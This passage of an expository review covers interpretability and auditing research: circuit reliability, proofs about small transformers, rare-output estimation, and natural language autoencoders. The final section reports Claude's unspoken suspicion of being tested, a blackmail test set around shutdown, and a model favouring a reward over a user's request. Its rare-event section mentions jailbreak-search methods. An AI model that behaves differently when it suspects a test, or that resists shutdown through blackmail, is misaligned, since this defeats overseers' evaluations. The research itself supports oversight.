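In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The figure is rough because it depends on how literally one takes verbs such as "encodes", and they acknowledge that some of this wording may just be habit in the field.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The table shows whether each of three candidate circuits predicts what the full network does when switched-off nodes are set to 0.

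| Circuit | Ordinary inputs | $X=0$, $A$ forced to 1 | $X=0$, $B$ forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ alone | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| $B$ alone | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| $A$ and $B$ | Correct | Correct | Correct |

All three circuits are perfect on ordinary inputs, so collecting more of these inputs doesn't help distinguish them. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help either, because $A$ alone and $B$ alone are the same size and have identical roles in the network. The researcher can tell the circuits apart only by forcing a node to a value it wouldn't otherwise have had.

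The example also shows how ablation can mislead. Switching off either $A$ or $B$ alone changes nothing, because the other still carries the signal. A researcher who tried one node at a time would conclude that neither matters. Something like this happens in real language models, where other attention heads contribute more after researchers switch off an important one.

### Whether disagreement reflects redundancy

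If models contain many interchangeable routes, two analysts may find different circuits and both be right. Makou and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They kept the copying task fixed and changed only how common the words were, from rare to very frequent. They tested five models on five sets of words, running each search three times, and obtained 75 circuits.

In the largest model, two searches on words of the same frequency gave circuits that shared 38.5% of their combined edges, and searches on different frequencies gave circuits that shared 36.6%. Edges that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency improved accuracy on the other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as on that one, so the differences between circuits don't show that the model handles rare and common words separately. In the four larger models, the edges that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99%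 of circuit performance.

The team also checked that its methods could detect a real difference. It trained small transformers to follow two different rules and confirmed by direct ablation that the rules used different components. The same analysis then found the difference. However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with common words reached only 71.7% accuracy on rarer words, while those found with rarer words reached 92.1% on common ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger.

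Mahale anticipated the reply that the GPT-2 circuits were redundant, and tested it. If they were interchangeable, they should get the same examples right. They agreed on 60% of examples, but given their accuracies, chance alone would produce almost all of that agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

The two results are compatible because the studies varied different things. Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and used one slow, careful search with fixed settings. Mahale changed the settings and used fast gradient-based searches. When Makou and colleagues tried a gradient-based method at matching circuit sizes, its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of their larger models, while ACDC's recovered 79% to 99%. Some of the disagreement Mahale measured may therefore come from weak search methods rather than from the model.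 That would be good news for circuit research in the long run, but it doesn't help an auditor who receives a circuit today and can't tell whether it reflects the model or a weak search method.

Other circuits appear very stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits in four models for distinguishing living from non-living things. Three searches that differed only in their sample of examples gave circuits with 80% to 100% overlap. In Mahale's study, the random seed, which also changes only the sample, mattered least of the choices. The overlap therefore suggests that the circuits are stable across samples, but it is little evidence that they would stay the same if other choices in the analysis changed.

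When several sets of components are each sufficient for a task, the claim that a circuit is one of them may be true and useful to a researcher. An engineer who wanted to remove a dangerous ability would need more information, because disabling one set could leave the others intact.

### Circuits as predictions

A stronger reply is that a good circuit predicts what will happen when someone intervenes on the model. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, decided before the analysis that a circuit would pass only if the predicted and measured effects of changing single components had a correlation above 0.99. The main test case was a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that checked whether brackets matched.

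McCann first predicted the effects with attribution patching, a popular shortcut that multiplies a gradient by the size of the proposed change. The correlation was negative in three of five trained networks, and the highest was only 0.585. On Pythia-70m it was 0.05. This is probably because gradients are small and noisy once training has finished, which makes them a poor guide to the effect of a large change. Many fast circuit searches rely on the same kind of approximation.

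Integrated gradients raised the correlation to more than 0.9995 on the bracket networks and 0.98 on Pythia-70m. McCann points out that this follows almost automatically because, as with inputs, the scores must add up to the full change in output, so they match the measured effect apart from rounding. A real test used one network's analysis to predict component effects in separately trained copies, and the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, well below the pass mark but well above zero.

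All these predictions concern altered networks. The most relevant result for an unaltered model is Sun's (2025) finding, cited by Makou and colleagues, that a circuit's stability across inputs predicted how well the model generalised. An auditor could use such a measure to learn something about how a model would behave on inputs that nobody has tried yet. It would be worth the effort only if it predicted this better than the model's accuracy on a varied set of test questions does.

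### Checks for a circuit claim

These studies suggest several checks that someone relying on a circuit could reasonably ask for:

- **A stated quantity.** The claim should name the behaviour, the inputs, the intervention and the expected size of the effect before anyone measures it.
- **A score for the chosen edges only.** Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that appears in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.
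- **Results for individual inputs.** A good average can hide failures. Later researchers found that the best-known circuit for indirect object identification fails on some harmless inputs.
- **Random controls.** The circuit should beat random circuits of equal size, and the method should score worse on randomised networks. Twenty randomised networks are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05.
- **Repeated analysis.** Mahale proposes that analysts list the defensible settings, publish the rule that turns a circuit into a claim, and report what share of the analyses support the claim and how many produced no circuit. The loosest standard in the study required 80% agreement.
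- **A new intervention.** The circuit should predict the result of a change that played no part in the search, ideally one that would separate it from its rivals.

Researchers have begun to build some of these checks into the search. *CIRCUS* (2026) reruns a search under many settings and sorts edges into a stable core, a group that depends on the settings, and noise. Its tests cover only models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and short factual prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the examples that define the behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that a circuit's score holds for every input within a set distance of a given one, whereas an ordinary search checks only a sample. The order in which the search visits components can still affect which circuit it finds, so the guarantee covers the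 circuit's performance but not its uniqueness.

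## Proofs and rare-event estimates for small transformers

A certificate that covers only the inputs near one example leaves out almost all the inputs a model could receive. A proof about accuracy over all possible inputs would cover the rest, but sampling can't provide one unless the tester tries every input. Sampling also fails to measure how often a model produces an output that appears once in a billion runs. Researchers have used white-box methods to produce both accuracy proofs and rare-event estimates, mostly for models small enough to check by brute force.

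### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one attention head and no MLP blocks. On average, the models answered 99.92% of sequences correctly.

There are $64^4$ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can run a model on all of them. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. But it takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations (140 trillion), and every extra number in the sequence multiplies that number by more than 64. Nobody could test every sequence for a language model with tens of thousands of possible tokens at each position.

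The team then worked out how the models find the largest number. The attention head gives each of the four numbers a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one in the number, and copies the numbers into the output in proportion to these weights. For 12, 50, 7 and 31, almost all the weight goes to 50. A harder case is 50, 49, 49 and 49, where 50 gets only about 53% of the weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since average accuracy barely changed when the team removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position.

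### How the mechanism shortens the proof

To turn this account into a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that take a model's weights and calculate a figure that can't exceed its true accuracy. Wherever the account leaves a gap, the program fills it with the value that would do the model most harm. One of these proofs is "cubic", meaning that its cost grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It saves work as follows:

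1. Take the sequence 12, 50, 7, 31. Its largest number is 50 and its last is 31, which leaves 12 and 7.
2. Attention averages its inputs, so the combined effect of 12 and 7 lies between the effect of having only 12s in those places and the effect of having only 7s.
3. If the model is right on all the simpler sequences that contain 50, 31 and at most one of the other numbers, it must therefore be right on the original.
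4. Check the simpler sequences, assuming the least favourable order. There are at most $64^3$ combinations of three numbers to consider, or about 262,000.

Shorter proofs rely on more of the account of how the model works. For example, the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its own size, so a program can group all sufficiently small numbers together and check only the worst case. The team tried 102 proof strategies. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the 151 models.

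| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder bounds on sums | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantee falls quickly for proofs that use even fewer operations. It also depends heavily on how carefully the program adds up its bounds. When two parts of a calculation depend on the same number, a crude bound lets that number take a different value in each part, which can't happen with a real input. Removing most of that slack doubled the sub-cubic guarantee with almost no extra computation.

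Random sampling would be a stronger alternative to the proof than brute force. Suppose a tester ran one of these models on 3,000 random sequences and saw three errors. Standard statistics would put its accuracy above 99.7% with 95% confidence, which is much closer to the truth than the proof's 95.3%. But the proof's figure can't be wrong. Unlike a sample, the proof also gives assurance about particular sequences that nobody has run, because the program counts a sequence only after showing that the model must answer it correctly.

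Gross and colleagues were more interested in using proofs to grade explanations. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better for models whose attention more closely matched the simplified account, although the relationship was loose. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a general way to score any explanation of a mechanism. The tightness of the bound measures the explanation's accuracy, and the efficiency of the proof measures its simplicity. This is useful for grading an explanation, but it is different from learning something new about a model, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

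### Small errors and worst cases

Proofs that take less computation give much weaker bounds because each simplification leaves a small error, and the program has to treat all the errors as pushing in the same harmful direction. If a hundred unexplained terms each add or subtract 1 at random, the total is usually around 10 in size, but in the worst case it is 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show why the terms partly cancel.

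The attention calculation multiplies several matrices together. Gross and colleagues could replace the product with a very simple matrix with only a small error. They then tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying, which also introduced only small errors. But the worst-case combination of those errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was useless.

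They suspect that many networks have no short, understandable reason why the errors don't build up. If so, getting better at finding circuits won't remove the difficulty. A researcher could understand every pattern in a network and still be unable to prove much about it, because the rest of the network has no pattern that a proof could use.

### Proofs for other networks

Proofs can help choose between rival explanations. Two earlier teams had given different accounts of how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) obtained no useful accuracy guarantee from those accounts alone. A proof based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on the five-object task,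 and it ran three times faster than brute force. For the other 55%, the weaker bound may mean that the account is wrong about those networks, or only that the proof is too loose.

A threefold saving is small, since brute force needs just 14,400 runs for this task. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) aims for a larger saving in a network that adds numbers the way hours add up on a clock. The network's MLP block approximately computes an integral. Knowing this might let a researcher bound the block's behaviour from its weights in time proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, whereas brute force takes time proportional to their product.

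So far, researchers have had to devise a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general recipe based on crosscoders. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The recipe would, in principle, turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it was trained on. It carries an error bound from one layer to the next:

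$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, $K_l$ is the largest factor by which that layer can magnify a difference, and $t_l$ is the new error the layer introduces. If every layer can triple a difference and adds an error of 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer and 36.4 after six. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the recipe produced meaningful bounds within a single MLP layer but none for the whole model.

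Part of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron, because the recipe approximates their joint effect by treating them separately. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps helped, raising the strongest feature's average share of the input to a neuron from 30% to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. The errors were still too large for a proof about the full model.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with larger models by proving something more modest. They asked how far an autoencoder's copy of an activation can stray from the original when someone rewords the input using synonyms. For every activation $h$ in a region built around the reworded versions, they certify a $\delta$ such that

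$$\|h - \mathrm{SAE}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta,$$

meaning that no single number in the copy is off by more than $\delta$. For an early layer of GPT-2, the certified $\delta$ was below 1 on average. That sounds small, but rewording the input shifted the model's own activations by about as much. In later layers the gap was wider. The proof method wasn't to blame, because direct attacks also found larger errors there.

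Special training cut the certified gap by about 90% at one layer of GPT-2. Even then, only two or three of an input's 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest when the input was reworded. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word. Their verifier can't yet follow a region of inputs through the whole model, so they built the region separately at each layer from examples. The guarantee can therefore help an auditor judge whether to trust the autoencoder at one layer, but it doesn't cover the model's output.

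### What a clean test record can rule out

A tester who can't prove that a bad output never happens may settle for an upper limit on its probability. The familiar 95% limit of about $3/n$ after $n$ clean runs comes from a short calculation. If the output has probability $p$, the chance of never seeing it in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$, and the limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

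$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Very small probabilities therefore take a lot of testing to rule out, but they matter for widely used models. As Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a model that answers a million queries a day and fails once in a million will fail about once a day on average. People may also seek out the rare inputs, as they do when they try to get around a model's safety training.

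### Searching for rare outputs, or extrapolating to them

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested whether white-box methods could estimate these probabilities better than sampling. They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to estimate neural networks' behaviour from their internals. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. For each kind, they chose 256 tokens that the model rarely produced and tried to estimate how often each would be its top prediction.

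The true probabilities ranged from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model on $2^{32}$ inputs, about 4.3 billion. They allowed each estimation method only $2^{16}$ model runs, or 65,536. With that many runs, a tester who sampled at random would usually never see the rare event, and the $3/n$ rule would then give an upper limit of about 1 in 22,000, which is higher than any of the true values.

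**Importance sampling** draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output common, then corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of input $x$ and $q(x)$ is its probability under the new distribution, each input that triggers the output counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1. Suppose a model outputs a certain token exactly when its prompt contains a codeword that appears in one prompt in 10,000. The tester draws 100 prompts, half of them with the codeword. Each of those 50 prompts counts as $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so the estimate is $50 \times 0.0002/100 = 0.0001$, the true probability.

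A good $q$ is hard to find when nobody knows the codeword. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find tokens that make the target output more likely. One of their methods adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. They based the walk on an existing algorithm for finding prompts that defeat a model's safety training.

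**Activation extrapolation** estimates how often a model produces a rare output without searching for inputs that trigger it. The main version runs the model on $n$ ordinary inputs, stores the activations just before the output, and splits each activation into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else. Pairing every part of the first kind with every part of the second gives $n^2$ artificial activations, so 65,536 real activations yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which may be false. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then estimates how often the gap closes.

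Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

The error measure penalises an estimate that is ten times too low by about 6.7 and one that is ten times too high by about 1.4. Both importance sampling methods scored better than the method that recombines activations, which scored better than the bell curve. The bell curve did barely better than giving the same guess for every token. Of the two importance sampling methods, adjusting tokens separately worked better on the smaller models and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

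### Whether the ranking holds

Parulekar and Liu (2026) revisit the same models and data in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, and their work changes how the earlier results should be interpreted. Importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens and then returns an estimate of zero, which the scoring formula can't handle. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula they had fitted with the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object, correctly, that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. The adjustment matters because it turns a zero into a reasonable small guess.

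They replaced the score with one that accepts zeros and added a method of their own, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It can treat a one-in-a-million event, for example, as six steps that each succeed one time in ten. The method starts from typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, generates variations on them and repeats.

When the scoring penalised underestimates and overestimates about equally, the new method scored best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the two-layer model. When the scoring penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination scored better than the new method because recombination tends to overestimate. An auditor who most fears missing a disaster might reasonably want that bias, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate. Parulekar and Liu's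 method relies on a fitted description of typical activations, and its estimates were sometimes far too low where that description was poor.

Uncertainty in the true values also makes the comparison less precise. An event with probability $10^{-9}$ should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so chance alone could easily halve or double its measured rate.

### Better search or better understanding

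Importance sampling did best in the original comparison because it was better at searching for inputs that trigger the behavior. It produces a probability and a set of these inputs, but doesn't explain why the model responds to them. Wu and Hilton say that any method of red-teaming (searching for inputs that make a model misbehave) can become an importance sampling method if the tester can calculate $p(x)/q(x)$. None of the four methods they tested was a gradient-free search, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from access to the model's internals.

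The methods that use activations don't explain much either. They describe the activations just before the output statistically, but don't show what the model computed to produce them. These experiments are good evidence that white-box access can produce estimates of behaviour that sampling can't with the same amount of computation, but not that this requires understanding the mechanism. Wu and Hilton needed true values to check the estimates against, so direct testing could also measure every probability in the test, given enough computing power.

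Searching must fail in some cases. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into a 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that code as zero. But anyone who knows what the function does can treat its output as random and estimate the probability at about $2^{-256}$. A language model might similarly have a harmful response that depends on a secret password, and understanding the mechanism would then be more useful than any search.

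The experiments are also far from realistic use. Importance sampling over inputs requires the exact probability of each input, which nobody knows for real users' messages. The behaviour studied was a single token, which a worried developer could simply block.

### Rare answers from chat models

Angell and colleagues studied much larger models by keeping the request fixed and asking how often a model would answer it harmfully if someone repeated it many times. They tested five open chat models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B, on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, an automatic judge found harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, the model had answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once.

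To estimate these probabilities, the team used steering to create a version of each model that gives harmful answers more often. They then sampled from that version and corrected for the change, as in ordinary importance sampling. The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around $10^{-4}$.

This is the most practical result of its kind so far, because the saving was measured on models people use. The altered model was built by steering, but the team mentions prompting and further training as alternatives, so this step may not require a white-box method. The probabilities are also about 100,000 times larger than the rarest ones in Wu and Hilton's test. And an estimate for one request is a poor guide to the next, since even harmless rewording could change the probability by several orders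 of magnitude.

### Estimates without sampling

Gross and colleagues suggested that researchers might avoid the build-up of worst-case errors by giving up guarantees and estimating what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has pursued a version of that idea. ARC treats whatever it can't explain about a network as random, so that small errors mostly cancel out. According to its *Competing with sampling*, ARC reorganised its research in 2025 around the more specific goal of beating random sampling at estimating what neural networks output.

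This is based on a conjecture that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture, as stated in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is that for any network architecture and any desired precision, some method that reasons from the weights does at least as well as sampling, averaged over random networks with that architecture. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability based on practical value. Under that definition, a researcher would understand a network to the extent that they could predict its average output with less computation than running it would take, even without an explanation that a person could read.

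A single neuron shows how reasoning can beat sampling. Suppose its input $X$ follows a standard bell curve and its output is $X$ when positive and 0 otherwise. A tester who averages 10,000 samples will typically be off by about 0.006. Calculus gives the exact answer:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X,0)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399$$

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of calculation to whole networks made of MLP layers. Its method summarizes the activations at each layer, including their averages, how they vary together and how far they depart from a bell curve. It calculates how each weight matrix changes this summary and approximates the effect of each nonlinear step. The summary at the last layer contains an estimate of the average output, made without running any inputs through the network.

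They proved that for networks of fixed depth with $n$ neurons per layer, the best version of the method reaches a given small error about $n$ times faster than sampling when $n$ is large enough. The proof covers a restricted class of nonlinear steps, but the experiments used ordinary ones. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed summaries did worse than sampling. All these comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code spends much of its running time on overheads that add little to that count.

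The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much compute as drawing 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities near two in a million with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same compute would almost always have given an estimate of zero. The method outperformed the alternatives down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,700.

All of these networks had random weights, so they had no meaningful learned behaviour to explain. ARC's post, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, says the method must handle trained networks to be of practical use. The team has one small indication of how hard that may be. When it used its estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than the usual method, possibly because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random.

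Wu, Lecomte and colleagues propose splitting a trained network's weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a remainder that can still be treated as random. They expect finding the structured part will probably require a record of the training run, which outside auditors seldom have. ARC has also opened a public contest to improve the estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* specifies that the contest also uses random MLPs.

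## Measuring whether Claude suspects it is being tested

Enough runs of a model will show how often it outputs a given token, but not how often it suspects a test without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders*, published in May 2026 by Claude's maker, Anthropic, reports internal signs of such unspoken suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The same signs appeared in 16% of runs of a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while writing code. In real conversations with users who had let Anthropic train on their data, the figure was under 1%. Claude never mentioned a test in the destructive-coding runs and seldom, if ever, did so on SWE-bench.

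The model was Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The percentages describe its activations, so they are relevant to its behaviour only if it acts differently when it treats its input as a test. Anthropic has separately used steering to study whether it does.

### Translating activations into English

The figures come from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that English text takes the place of the list of features. The team made two copies of the model under study and trained them together. For an activation $h$, a training step goes like this:

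1. One copy, the activation verbalizer (AV), receives $h$ in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description $z$.
2. The other copy, the activation reconstructor (AR), reads only the description and produces its own list of numbers, $AR(z)$.
3. Training adjusts the verbalizer towards descriptions that lead to a small error, and adjusts the reconstructor to make fewer errors on the descriptions it receives.

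The quantity they minimise is the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(h)}\left[\|h - AR(z)\|_2^2\right]$$

The team reports this as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\|h-\bar h\|_2^2}$$

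If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder gives 0.2, the FVE is 0.6. A perfect copy scores 1.

A model that has never received an activation in place of a word writes nonsense when it gets one. The team therefore began by training both copies on summaries of text snippets. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries when asked what a language model reading each snippet would be "thinking about". The team admits that this prompt is leading and introduces biases they did not study. The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after this initial training and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of all training.

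### What a good reconstruction leaves open

The loss doesn't require the description to be true. If the verbalizer always wrote "Portugal" for texts about Peru, the reconstructor could learn to map "Portugal" to activations for Peru, and the score wouldn't drop. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this its central objection. The score measures whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, and a description can do that while being wrong about what the activation represents.

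The most extreme version would be a private code between the two copies. Researchers looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes reduced the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

An explanation in ordinary words can still be false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in which the experimenters asked Claude to fill the warm-start summaries with false statements. It reports that this version reached a final FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal one, although a grader found 99.3% of its claims implausible. Even in the normal version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

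A companion experiment, in which the experimenters added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, had a more favourable result. Training removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training seems to remove irrelevant statements quickly, but false ones can survive if they vary with the input in a way the reconstructor can learn.

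Much of the score may also come from a small part of the description. The same experimenters trained a version using only the last paragraph of each summary, which is about the text's final word, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. A remark about a test elsewhere in the description might therefore barely affect the score, and training would then do little to keep such remarks accurate.

True statements can go unrewarded too. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) show that the lowest achievable error for a description is $2 - 2\|\mu\|$, where $\mu$ is the average of the activations compatible with it. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description correctly narrows it to east or west. Those two directions cancel out, so $\mu$ is still zero and the lowest achievable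 error is still 2. Their alternative method rewards a description for narrowing the range of possible activations. On three open models, it kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of false claims.

### From descriptions to a percentage

To calculate a rate of evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. An automatic grader checked the descriptions for signs of evaluation awareness, and a transcript counted as aware if at least one description showed them. Two authors graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their labels matched the grader's on 97%.

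This rule magnifies rare errors. If the grader wrongly flags a share $e$ of descriptions and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag a share $1-(1-e)^{50}$ of transcripts. With $e$ at 0.6%, that is 26%. So an error rate too low to show up reliably among 186 descriptions could, in principle, produce the whole SWE-bench figure. The real conversations are much better evidence against this than the 186 descriptions are. Under 1% of those transcripts were flagged, which implies an error rate of at most about 0.02% per description, at least for text of that kind.

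The result also depends on what the grader counts as awareness. On SWE-bench, it counted the description "Consistent with swebench task format" but not "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code". On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question". But a student can recognise an old exam question in a textbook without believing that an exam is under way. Some of the 26% may be recognition of this sort, which would be less worrying than a suspicion of being watched.

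The measure exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The exception is a blackmail test, where the autoencoder flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own statements did. In this test, the model learns that an engineer is about to have it shut down and is also having an affair. In one transcript where the model neither blackmailed him nor mentioned a test, a description from the autoencoder read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The authors attribute the lower count to taking only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, but they also found that descriptions right next to an open mention of testing failed to reflect it, so the method clearly misses some awareness.

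### Making the inputs more or less realistic

The authors had no ground truth because nobody can observe how the model interprets its situation. They varied conditions that should make the model more or less likely to treat its input as a test, then checked whether the measure changed in the predicted direction.

The researchers compared the 16 evaluations with real use, including conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged as harmful. Those conversations look more like safety tests than ordinary conversations do. Rates on real use were low. The grader flagged two of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and in both someone was designing an evaluation.

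They also asked Claude to rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more natural. For example, a multiple-choice question about an unknown compound became a message from a chemist who had just made it and wanted help reading the results. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Finally, they steered the model by taking the difference between its activations on a prompt saying that it was being tested and on a matched prompt, then adding or subtracting that direction at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure, even where the model never mentioned a test.

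These results make it very unlikely that the measure is just noise, but they are weaker evidence that it tracks suspicion. A verbalizer that merely described the text would also stop mentioning a "GPQA-style question" once the question was rewritten to no longer look like GPQA. Steering avoids that problem because the prompt stays the same, but it adds a "testing" direction directly to the activations that the verbalizer reads. A better test would run one unaltered prompt many times and check whether the model behaves differently in the runs that the tool flags.

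Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure correlates with the model's credence that it is being tested. They say the measure isn't calibrated, so a reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time. The paper doesn't support reading its headline figures as absolute rates. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions.

### Checks on rhyme, language and reward

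The authors tested some other descriptions by using them to steer the model. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The descriptions mentioned rabbits at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The authors rewrote the description at that point to be about a mouse and a house, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two results as a steering direction.

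Under strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

Adding the word "mouse" to a description might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment rules out that explanation for a different case. Under the model's instructions, even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd number, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and used the edited version to steer the model. It then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than when they steered with a random direction. However, the original behaviour depended on small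 details of the prompt and apparently didn't appear in the public version of the model.

The language case has the most convincing outside check. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. In the Russian transcript, these mentions began before the word "vodka", an obvious possible cue, and the model still answered in Russian when the authors changed "vodka" to "champagne". They guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left untranslated, and later found training data that matched.

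Reading descriptions produced this new and checkable finding, but the finding doesn't quantify the model's behaviour. Nobody measured how long an engineer would have taken to find the faulty data by searching for English prompts with foreign-language answers, which might have been an obvious search once someone knew that the model was switching languages.

### Invented details

Descriptions often contain made-up claims. One description of the carrot couplet quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which wasn't in the prompt. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* used a smaller Claude model to check the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims against the source text. The check confirmed 64% of claims about themes, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details.

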